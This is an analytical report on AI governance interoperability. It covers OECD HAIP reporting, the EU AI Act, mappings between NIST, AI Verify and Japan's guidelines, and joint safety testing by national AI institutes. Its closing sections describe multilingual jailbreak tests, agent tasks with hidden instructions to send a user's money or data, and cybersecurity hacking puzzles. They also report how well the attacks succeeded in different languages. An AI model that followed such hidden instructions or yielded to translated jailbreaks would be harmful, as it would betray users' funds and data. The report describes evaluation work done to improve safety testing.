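In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of large models can sign the code as a way of showing that they meet the Act. *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD blog post by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements the EU regime covers, and that 58% of these align strongly or partly. The post gives their own views, not the OECD's.

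The second figure is a share of the first, so about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58) align at least partly with EU requirements. About 34% concern something the EU regulates but align weakly or not at all, and the remaining 20% fall outside the EU regime. Ségerie and Salter call this "substantial overlap", which is a fair description of the subjects covered but a less apt one of the content, because more than half of the questions don't reach even partial alignment.

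CeSIA does not appear to have published the mapping or its method, so it is unclear how many of the 46% align strongly and what CeSIA counted as a question. It probably included at least some of the follow-ups, because the figures don't fit the 31 numbered questions, since 25 out of 31 is 81% and no whole number out of 25 comes to 58%. The result also combines the Act and the code, but the code doesn't apply to the hiring company, which doesn't develop general-purpose models. The company therefore cannot tell how much of the overlap would remain if CeSIA had compared the questionnaire only with the rules for high-risk systems.

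"Partly" can leave a large gap, as in question 21, where a company explains how it has built AI risk management into its governance. The company ticks the bodies involved, such as the board, senior managers or a committee, then describes who advises, who decides, who is finally accountable and how often it reviews its policies.

Commitment 8 of the EU code covers the same subject. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must describe the allocation in its safety and security framework, which sets out how it will manage the most serious risks. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

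A developer that has done all this can answer question 21 from its files, but a company that starts from question 21 may have much more to do. It could truthfully tick "senior management oversight" and name the executive who makes the final decisions without having made anyone responsible for assurance. Question 21 also doesn't cover whether the people in charge of risk have a budget. The Commission's publication is a study of how to interpret Commitment 8, and it focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarifying. If developers find the EU's own wording hard to apply, a regulator has little basis for inferring from a few ticked boxes that they have applied it correctly.

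### Why EU paperwork helps with a report but not the reverse

Ségerie and Salter sensibly suggest that a company can use evidence prepared for EU compliance when it files a HAIP report. A company that has prepared for the AI Act should already have a description of its risk process, test results, incident procedures and the names of the people responsible. It can shorten these, remove confidential details and add answers on subjects EU law doesn't cover, such as projects for the public benefit. Because HAIP's questions are broad, almost any honest description will answer them fully.

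The same breadth means that a complete report does not show compliance with EU law, because a company can answer "no" to a question and still complete the report. For example, it can answer "no" to Question 23, which asks whether it documents the steps it takes after an incident. It can also tick "not currently implemented" when asked which controls it applies to AI agents. These admissions are useful, and the OECD publishes them without further consequence. Where EU law requires the same practice, a company that gave the same answer would be admitting a breach. The 46% is therefore the share of questions that touch on EU duties in a similar way, and it does not show whether any given company has met those duties.

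The mapping also runs only from the questionnaire to the EU regime, so it doesn't show what share of EU requirements the questions cover. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, proposes checking links between legal texts in both directions. The analyst describes the link from the first text, reconstructs it from the second, and checks that the two descriptions agree. Fabiano applied this method to 14 legal instruments surrounding the AI Act and found six wrong article references and three links whose legal character had been misdescribed.

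Fabiano also sorts the links by kind. A presumption of conformity is a much stronger link than a shared subject. Judging by the published figures, CeSIA's mapping shows only shared subjects. The OECD said of the first version that taking part "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks".

There is also the practical obstacle that a HAIP report mostly describes how an organisation works in general, whereas a European authority has to judge a particular product or model. The hiring company might truthfully report that it tests its systems for bias before release, but an authority examining the ranking tool would need to know which groups the company compared, how many applicants were in the sample, what differences it found and what it did about them. Some of that is likely to be confidential, and the OECD tells organisations to leave confidential and proprietary information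 out of their reports.

The EU already has its own way to get information from developers. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU code, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* records the Commission's promise that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers that show compliance in other ways. The Commission has made no such promise about HAIP reports. If the Commission doubts what a developer tells it, it can, unlike the OECD, demand documents, have the model evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains. CeSIA has campaigned for the Commission to use these powers, so its interest in HAIP doesn't suggest that it wants a voluntary report to replace the law.

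The European Commission's web post *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP* similarly distinguishes between the AI Act, which sets the legal requirements, and a HAIP report, which lets an organisation show what it does beyond the minimum. The HAIP scheme offers two degrees of interoperability, a shared vocabulary and some reuse of evidence, mostly from the EU file in the HAIP report. It does not provide for recognition of assessments because it does not include any.

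### What a reader can compare

A report with no legal effect can still be useful to customers, researchers and officials if it lets them compare companies. The first version made comparison hard. Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. About a third relied heavily on links, sometimes in place of an answer. If a company later changes a linked page, readers can no longer tell what it reported at the time.

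The answers were also hard to test. Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out. Many described red teaming and safety evaluations, but few gave error rates or benchmark results. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the wording of the questions, because many asked "Does your organization do X?" and drew little detail about how. Some of the large model developers gave less detail in their reports and pointed to policies they had published elsewhere, even though these companies face the most public scrutiny and have the staff to answer at length.

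This affects how much one can conclude from *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito's OECD analysis of the first 20 reports. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports its finding that larger developers tend to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and inform clients through their contracts. That is plausible, but it rests on what the companies chose to write, and a small firm that tells its clients about risks privately will look less thorough in a public report.

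Version 2.0 fixes some of these problems. Respondents state their role and tick boxes, so a reader can compare application developers with one another and count how many report a given practice. The OECD now asks directly who has final accountability for decisions about risk, one of the details that Bogen and colleagues found missing.

The first detailed counts, in OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, concern AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, for purposes including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model. One of the more careful respondents, a firm with fewer than ten employees, checks what each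 AI tool could do without human action.

The count of eight is the most interesting, because an agent with access to a payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. It is also the least certain. The questionnaire has a box for agent-specific ways of identifying risk, so a blank answer there is probably informative. But it has no box for assessing an agent together with everything it can reach, so some of the other 18 organisations may do this and not have thought to mention it.

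These counts also do not represent the industry as a whole, because the thirty-one organisations chose to report, and those with poor practices had good reason not to. A comparison with 2025 would also be unreliable, because both the questions and many of the respondents are different.

Ticked boxes also make unequal practices look the same. Two companies may both tick "internal red teaming" even if one had a team attack its model for a month and the other had one engineer do it for an afternoon. Similarly, the OECD asks companies in question 1A how they decide when a severe risk becomes unreasonable, but each sets its own limit. Two sellers of hiring software could therefore both report that their products stay within acceptable risk, even if one tolerates twice as many wrongly rejected applicants.

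Independent checks would help more than adding tick-box questions. Bogen and colleagues recommended that reports state which parts an outsider had audited, who did the audit and what they found. In version 2.0, companies can tick a box for red teaming by independent third parties, and the OECD asks whether a national AI safety institute took part. The OECD does not ask whether anyone has audited the report itself. Scoring the reports would be another way to make them comparable, but participating companies objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed it.

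For now, a report is most useful for deciding what to ask. An employer choosing between two hiring tools can check whether each seller has a channel for reporting incidents and who approves a release, then ask for evidence. A regulator can ask with more authority. If a European authority obtains a seller's technical file, it can compare the bias tests in it with those the seller described publicly.

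## What have pairs of governments agreed?

Unlike the OECD, a government can tell its own regulators what to accept. Two governments could therefore go further than a shared questionnaire by agreeing to accept work that companies had done under each other's frameworks. The United States has held talks on AI frameworks with the EU, Singapore and Japan. These talks have produced lists of definitions and mappings between frameworks, but no commitment by any regulator to accept such work.

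### The transatlantic roadmap

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 so that senior officials could discuss trade, supply chains and new technology. In December 2022 the council published a plan for AI, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*. The EU AI Act was still a proposal then and NIST's framework a draft, so each side could in principle have changed its text to fit the other's.

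Under the roadmap, three groups of experts would agree on shared terms, cooperate on standards and measurement tools, and track the risks of AI. Throughout, the roadmap uses verbs that governments choose when they do not want to create a legal obligation. The two sides "intend to" build an online collection of metrics and methods and "expect to" support studies of existing tools. The roadmap also states that the choice of metrics for the collection "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties", so a European authority could have ignored a test for bias in hiring software even if the experts had agreed on it.

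The roadmap lists, but doesn't resolve, three questions on which the two sides might disagree: who should assess risks, whether companies should have a legal duty to run a risk management system, and how much governments should leave to voluntary measures. These questions matter most to the company selling hiring software, because they decide whether its risk file is legally required or voluntary.

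| Promise in December 2022 | Public result |
|---|---|
| Shared terms | Two editions of a list, in May 2023 and April 2024 |
| Survey of international standards | In May 2023 the Council reported a mapping of each side's part in standards work |
| Online collection of metrics and methods | No sign of publication |
| Tracker of existing and emerging risks | No sign of publication |
| Joint tests and benchmarks | No sign of publication |

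The Council's last joint statement, in April 2024, mentions only one finished product of the roadmap, the list of terms, though it would have been the natural place to announce the other items. It reports more in other fields, including a commonly recognised international standard for charging heavy-duty electric vehicles. The Council could evidently help to produce technical agreements, but it had not yet done so on AI.

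### Sixty-five terms, but not "risk"

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* covers 65 terms. For most of them, experts put a definition from EU sources beside one from US sources and then wrote or chose a joint definition. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the first edition to the Council's meeting of 31 May 2023.

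Sometimes this was easy. For "profiling", both columns contain the definition from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For "trustworthy AI", the experts mostly joined the two definitions end to end. In the EU half, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The NIST half adds characteristics such as safety, security, explainability and fairness. Both sides could accept the result because neither had to give anything up. A company reading it would not learn what to do if, for example, making its software easier to explain also made it less accurate.

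The experts set aside another 41 terms as "pending" because lawmakers or other institutions were still defining them. These include "risk", "harm", "provider", "developer", "user", "conformity" and "artificial intelligence". It was reasonable to avoid interfering with legislation, but these words determine what a law covers and who has to comply with it, so the hiring company needed to know whether it was a "provider" much more than it needed a joint definition of "neural network".

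For the second edition, in April 2024, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council asked outside experts for comments and received 34 contributions in four weeks. The six experts in charge, three of them from NIST, then amended 24 terms and added 13. Four of the new terms came from the pending list: "AI system", "lifecycle of an AI system", "training data" and "deep fake". "Risk", "harm", "provider" and "conformity" were still missing, although the European Parliament had already adopted the AI Act, and the experts took their definition of "deep fake" from it. They could also have put the Act's definition of "risk" beside NIST's, which would have shown the disagreement described earlier over whether a risk can also be an opportunity.

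No one commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as "evidence of an emerging consensus". That seems optimistic, because with so few contributions, the lack of comments could equally mean that nobody cared much about those definitions.

Some of the revisions are useful. In the second edition, "bias" means that a system treats groups differently, and "harmful bias" means that this has negative effects such as discrimination. With these terms, the hiring company could report that its software ranks younger applicants higher on average and discuss separately whether the difference is unfair. It could not use the terms as a defence, because the experts wrote in the first edition that they were not aiming for "complete harmonisation or total alignment" of the two legal systems, so a court or regulator would apply the definition in its own law.

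### What survived 2025

USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (April 2024) calls progress on the roadmap "essential to minimize divergence as appropriate" between the two emerging systems of AI regulation. The words "as appropriate" let each side decide how much divergence it wants. Neither side agreed to change a rule or to consult the other before making one. The only new institutional step on AI oversight was a planned dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute.

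Both the EU and the United States held elections later that year. Eunews reported that the Commission disclosed nothing about the Council's future. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy*, a German foundation's assessment of the Council, found that it had helped officials exchange information at the technical level but had largely failed to deliver clear policy outputs. That description fits its work on AI, in which specialists from both sides compared definitions and produced a reference document.

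Since the change of US administration in January 2025, the Council does not appear to have held another ministerial meeting or issued a third edition of the list. Trade relations now rest on a joint statement of 21 August 2025, which the EU was still working to implement in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States* (2026). CAP Reform's *Navigating the EU-U.S. trade relationship* mentions AI in its summary of the deal as a planned EU purchase of at least €40 billion of US AI chips.

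Both editions of the list remain on NIST's website. The US trade representative's office keeps the April 2024 statement in an archive that it no longer updates, which is normal after a change of government and is not a withdrawal. Neither side had taken on any obligations, so the roadmap was easy to agree on in 2022 and the work could stop without an announcement.

### How AI Verify works

The United States and Singapore took on the narrower task of comparing two existing documents, NIST's framework and AI Verify. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Personal Data Protection Commission launched AI Verify in May 2022.

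AI Verify consists of a checklist and a software toolkit. The checklist covers 11 principles, such as transparency, safety, fairness and accountability. Each process check describes something a company should do and the evidence that would show the company has done it. One transparency check in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is for an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. In the foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, a guide to an earlier version, the company answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable" to each check, and "Yes" means it has documents to prove it.

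The toolkit runs technical tests on the model itself. In 2023 these covered fairness, explainability and robustness (whether the model still works when it receives unexpected input). They worked only for models that learn from labelled examples, such as one trained on past job applicants marked "hired" or "rejected", and not for large language models. A company could run the tests itself or bring in an outsider.

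AI Verify sets no pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that AI Verify verifies a system's "claimed performance" and does not define ethical standards. Suppose the hiring company claims that its software shortlists men and women at similar rates, but the test finds that it shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The company could publish the report with those figures and go on selling the software, although its customers could see that the claim was doubtful.

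### One row of the 2023 mapping

On 13 October 2023, Singapore announced that it and the United States had "made their AI Governance frameworks interoperable". They did this by completing a joint mapping between AI Verify and NIST's framework, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) from MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry. The announcement also included plans for future work. The two countries "intend to launch" a joint group on AI governance and "will increase" their exchanges on research, including on testing and certification.

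The mapping, published by NIST (2023), is three pages long. It has 19 rows, one for each category in NIST's framework, and each row lists the related AI Verify checks by number. The numbers mean little to a reader without the checklist, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024), a companion to the Forum's explanation of the mapping, prints the text of each check beside its number.

The first row is for Govern 1, the category under which an organisation should have transparent and effective policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. The row lists 17 entries under nine headings.

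| AI Verify heading | Checks | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1.1.1 | Follows Singapore's data protection guidance |
| Reproducibility | 3.2.1, 3.11.1, 3.14.1 | Verifies data quality, records the distribution of inputs and results, and monitors the system after launch |
| Safety | 4.1.1, 4.3.1 | Reports the system's risks to the people accountable for it and assigns someone to review it in use |
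| Security | 5.4.1, 5.5, 5.7 | Secures the system during development, in use and at the end of its life |
| Robustness | 6.1.1, 6.5 | Keeps data current and representative and plans for attacks |
| Fairness | 7.2, 7.7, 7.8 | Tests for bias throughout, lets people flag problems and has ways to ensure fairness |
| Data governance | 8.3.1 | Assesses its data practices against rules and standards and fixes problems |
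| Human agency and oversight | 10.1.2 | Organises information for the people who review and monitor the system |
| Organisational considerations | 12.1 | "In development" |

Suppose the hiring company has documents showing that it did everything in the right-hand column, and an American customer asks whether it meets Govern 1. The company has good evidence for its ranking software, but AI Verify examines a particular system, while Govern 1 concerns practices "across the organization". If the company also sells an untested chatbot for interviewing applicants, the customer won't learn that from the AI Verify documents. The customer would still want to see a policy that covers both products.

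Conversely, a company could have excellent policies under Govern 1 and still fail several of the checks. The wording of Govern 1 doesn't require it to record the statistical distribution of its input data. A company with no business in Singapore also has little reason to follow Singapore's guidance on data protection, which is the first entry in the row. Most of the entries are examples of what a good policy might lead a company to do, but the mapping doesn't label them as examples or show which matter most.

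Check 12.1 falls outside AI Verify's 11 principles. It sits under a twelfth heading for matters concerning the organisation as a whole, which is also the subject of Govern 1. When FPF published the text of the checks in January 2024, three months after the declaration, the entry for 12.1 read only "[In development]". Six of the 19 rows in the mapping rely partly on the twelfth heading. The AI Verify Foundation used it again in its June 2024 mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, where 12.1 corresponds to the standard's controls on resources such as data and staff. The current checklist has no such heading. It has also grown from 85 checks in the earlier version to 106, so a company that follows the numbers in the 2023 mapping may now find a different check or none at all.

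### What the matches leave out

Each NIST category corresponds to several checks, and many checks correspond to several categories. Check 7.2, on testing for bias throughout a system's life, appears in ten of the 19 rows, either alone or as part of a range. Some rows cite whole blocks of the checklist. The row for Map 2, on categorising an AI system, lists every check from Reproducibility 3.1 to 3.14.

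Future of Privacy Forum attributes this to the documents' different purposes, since NIST's framework is for managing risk and AI Verify is for testing systems and the practices around them. That is a good reason for the overlaps, but it makes the number of matches a poor measure of progress. The hiring company could adopt one bias-testing procedure and find it listed under more than half of NIST's categories without coming close to finishing any of them.

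The two agencies mapped only the process checks. They left out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST has no toolkit to match them with. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the tests can still help a company follow NIST's framework. Under Measure 2.11, for instance, NIST suggests metrics such as statistical parity, which compares how often different groups get a favourable result. AI Verify's software can calculate such metrics.

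The omission is understandable but unfortunate. For the hiring company, the mapping covers checking whether the company has a process for testing bias, but not the test of how biased the software is, from which a customer in New York or Singapore would learn far more.

### The 2025 mapping for generative AI

In 2024 NIST published a profile that applies its framework to generative AI, with suggested actions for each part. A mapping of this profile to AI Verify followed in May 2025, the same week that Singapore extended AI Verify to generative AI. The hiring company would use the mapping if its software relied on a large language model to read CVs.

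It is more precise than the 2023 mapping. NIST lists more than 200 actions and matches each with between one and four AI Verify checks, almost always identified by exact number. A compliance officer who has finished an action can look up one or two checks instead of 17.

Even with the added detail, the officer cannot tell how good each match is. Every action in the table has at least one counterpart, and no column shows partial matches or gaps. Two frameworks that different agencies wrote for different purposes are unlikely to correspond so completely, and some of the checks match their actions only very loosely. For example, the table matches Accountability 9.1.1, which in the earlier checklist was about adapting an organisation's structures and rules, to 13 different actions.

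The 2025 mapping differs from the 2023 one in two other ways. In 2023 Singapore referred to "requirements within both frameworks", but the stated purpose of the 2025 mapping is to help organisations align their work with the two countries' "recommendations", which is the more accurate word. NIST also lists itself as the provider of the 2023 document and Singapore's IMDA as the provider of the 2025 one, though this may only reflect who prepared each document. The work with Singapore continued under the new US administration, while the work with the EU apparently did not. Mapping voluntary documents to each other takes a few specialists and no agreement about how to regulate, which probably made the work with Singapore easier to continue.

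### What "interoperable" meant

Singapore's declaration describes a mapping, one of the weaker degrees of interoperability, and does not provide for recognition of assessments or rules. The mapping can help a company reuse evidence by showing which AI Verify documents may be worth sending to a customer who asks about NIST's framework.

Both frameworks are voluntary, so neither government had a requirement to waive or a foreign certificate to accept. An American employer could take an AI Verify report as evidence of good risk management both before and after October 2023.

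The mapping did not change the rules that bind the hiring company, such as New York City's audit requirement. MDDI expected it to give companies greater clarity and reduce their compliance costs. The expectation about clarity seems right. Lower costs are plausible for a company that already uses both frameworks, because the mapping saves it some hours of comparing documents. But MDDI gave no estimate, and most of the cost of compliance comes from doing the tests and writing the records.

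The Future of Privacy Forum went further, writing that the mapping's practical relevance for organisations active in both countries "cannot be overstated". It saw the mapping as a step towards "cross-border interchangeable use of frameworks". That seems a long way off, judging by the Govern 1 row, where a company that has completed one side has not completed the other.

Singapore's use of "interoperable" is defensible under a broad definition such as the Policy Network on AI's, which covers almost any tool for cooperation. But an assessment in one country does not count in the other, though a business reader could easily take the declaration to mean that it now does.

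### The mappings with Japan

The United States and Japan made no such declaration, but Japan's AI safety institute worked with NIST on two mappings between NIST's framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. Japan AISI (2024) describes the purpose as "confirmation of the interrelationship" between the documents.

NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, compares terms in NIST's framework and Japan's guidelines and records gaps in both. The Japanese guidelines do not define privacy, explainability or interpretability, and NIST's framework does not define "human-centric", the basis for everything else in the Japanese guidelines. The documents also treat bias differently. NIST distinguishes systemic, computational and human bias. The Japanese guidelines have no categories, but under them businesses should accept that some bias is unavoidable and judge whether what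 remains is acceptable in light of human rights and diverse cultures.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, from September 2024, compares 39 topics and has a column for similarities and differences, which the US–Singapore mappings lack. According to this column, for example, NIST focuses on shutting down an AI system safely, while Japan focuses on what to tell the people affected. But only six topics have such a comment. The other 33 are marked "No differences noted", including privacy, explainability and fairness, where the first mapping had shown clear differences.

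The two mappings don't strictly contradict each other, because a document can discuss privacy at length without defining it. But a reader with only the second mapping would get the wrong idea about bias. The hiring company would do better to start with the first.

### AI clauses in trade agreements

All of these documents are statements or reference material. Trade agreements, by contrast, are treaties, in which "shall" normally creates an obligation. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined later. In the agreement's article on AI, the parties "recognise" the importance of governance frameworks and acknowledge the benefits of ultimately making them "internationally aligned". They also agree that they "shall endeavour" to promote the adoption of such frameworks and to take international principles into account.

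The article is binding, but it only requires governments to try. It would be hard to accuse a government of a breach for promoting a framework quite unlike its partners', as long as it had considered principles such as transparency and fairness. The article does not require any regulator to accept a foreign assessment.

The EU and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement in May 2025. It has firmer rules on matters such as cross-border data flows and the protection of source code, but none that requires either side to accept assessments made under the other's AI framework. If the hiring company sent its AI Verify report to a European authority, the authority could read it but would still have to judge the software under the AI Act.

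## Can safety institutes rely on one another's tests?

A foreign test result is harder to judge than a foreign document, which a regulator can read and ask to have completed, because a result can be reported as a single figure without showing most of the choices behind it. Suppose one institute reports that a language model refuses 95% of harmful requests and another reports 85%. The developer may have changed the model between the two tests. Or the institutes may have used different requests, cut off long answers at different points, or disagreed about what counts as a refusal. An institute can accept another's result only if both would have measured the same thing in the same way.

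AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. If the company that sells hiring software runs its product on another developer's language model, it can't examine that model as closely as a government can, and it would gain if one institute's finding counted in all its markets. The institutes have compared their methods since 2024, and there is now some evidence of how far their results differ and why.

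### A network of ten members

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and the network as the start of a new phase of cooperation on AI safety.

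The members needed such a network partly because institutes that shared results were not yet running the same tests. Days before the launch, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the two institutes had examined the same Anthropic model but run "separate but complementary tests". Separate tests cover more than identical ones would, but they can't show whether the two institutes would have reached the same result on the same test.

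The network's early agenda was fairly broad. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists a joint statement on risk assessment, a first round of joint testing, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The new name drops the word "safety", and the members now concentrate on the science of evaluating AI.

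The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. Members may still be able to agree on how to score a maths test, but these national aims may matter more when they choose which behaviour to test for, because that choice depends on what each government regards as harmful.

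Adan and colleagues found three published joint exercises, the latest from July 2025. The table leaves out a cybersecurity part of the second exercise.

| Exercise | Models | Material | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | 14 in one benchmark | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025, multilingual | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 10 | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
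| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks per language | 9 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two, unnamed | 119 hacking tasks | Not compared | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

### One model, three scores

The first exercise was a trial of the process, and the institutes deliberately chose well-known tests. The US institute found the model 96.4% accurate on school maths problems, while Singapore's first figure was 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Both had given the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

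The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two details that nobody could have found from the scores alone: how the software picked the final answer out of the text and how long an answer could be. With the mistake corrected, Singapore's figure was 96.2%, or about 63 more correct answers per 1,000 than before.

The network called the corrected results aligned, which is roughly right. But the UK's score of 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the US score, which is more than the sum of the two institutes' margins of error (1.1 points).

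A reading test produced a wider gap, though none of the institutes had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the UK. The US institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic ones. The US score better indicates what the model can do with help, while the UK score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. Another institute would need to know which of these it wanted to measure before using either score.

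### Ten languages and a machine judge

For the second exercise, Singapore's institute gave two models the same prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, as well as jailbreaking prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third model marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and then people who knew the language marked the answers too.

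Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but some gaps were large. Japan's institute found that attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

An outside test on a smaller model had a similar result. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. That rate is approximate because the test relied on machine translation and used a small model as the judge.

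In the second exercise, the machine judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. When it erred, the judge tended to accept answers that the markers had rejected. For one model, Japanese markers rejected 81 of 400 answers, while the judge rejected only 41, all of which the markers had also rejected. An institute relying on the judge would therefore have reported 10% of the answers as unacceptable instead of 20%. The most common cause of these errors was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

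The true disagreement may be larger, because the Japanese markers could see the judge's verdict while they worked. For the third exercise, Singapore kept the verdicts out of the main marking sheet.

Translation caused a different problem. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent word meaning "copy". A model that refused the first and helped with the second would not necessarily have weaker safeguards in Malay. Differences in law can also change a test. One prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and Canada's institute pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, so an answer that is acceptable in Canada could be a violation in a country where copyright lasts longer.

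### Agents are harder to compare

Nine members, not including the US, tested AI agents in the third exercise. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

In the first part, some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. To pass, the agent had to refuse the malicious tasks, accept the harmless ones, and ignore the hidden instructions.

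The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, found that the agents often began a harmful task but failed to complete it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. In one category the smaller model did better in Farsi than in English, probably because it was worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions. The institute expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

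Even the shared English results differed between sections of the report. For the larger model, Canada's section gives a pass rate of 57.1% and France's gives 60%. The two institutes may have treated unusable answers differently. With 156 tasks and one run per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

Machine judges did worse at marking agents than at marking conversations. One judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

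The institutes also had to decide how far to adapt tasks to each country. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users know. This made the test more realistic than a literal translation would have been, but not quite the same as the original. Members can't fully have both realism and consistency, so they would have to decide which matters more before comparing scores across languages.

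### When the test is at fault

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two models on two public sets of hacking puzzles. They agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes had little effect, except for changes to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, one model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39%, while the other's hardly changed. The institutes suspect that the second model was steadier because other settings already limited its randomness. Even if two institutes use the same temperature, then, they may not be treating two models alike. The report's results section attributes the drop to "Model E", but its closing list of findings attributes it to "Model F", so an institute that read only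 the findings would adjust the wrong model.

The number of attempts per puzzle also mattered. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39. One attempt per puzzle would therefore be weak evidence of which puzzles a model can solve. The uncertainty in the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

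Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues note that the puzzles could still be solved in other ways, so these shares overstate how many failures the faults caused.

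Because of these faults, matching scores on the same test are a weaker reason for one institute to rely on another's results. Both may have used the same broken puzzle. If the aim is to find out whether a model is dangerous, a shared fault that makes the model look weak is worse than an obvious disagreement, because matching scores give nobody a reason to investigate.

### Who can repeat a test

An institute that doubts another's result can best resolve the doubt by running the test again. Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the members that led them also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of the exercises. They translated, marked and analysed answers, and Kenya also designed tasks, which Singapore then ran and scored with its own tools.

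The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or lacked the means to do more. Canada is rich, so money can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues observe that the machine judges were least reliable in languages whose speakers had the least control over them. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili, but they could not change the scoring tools.

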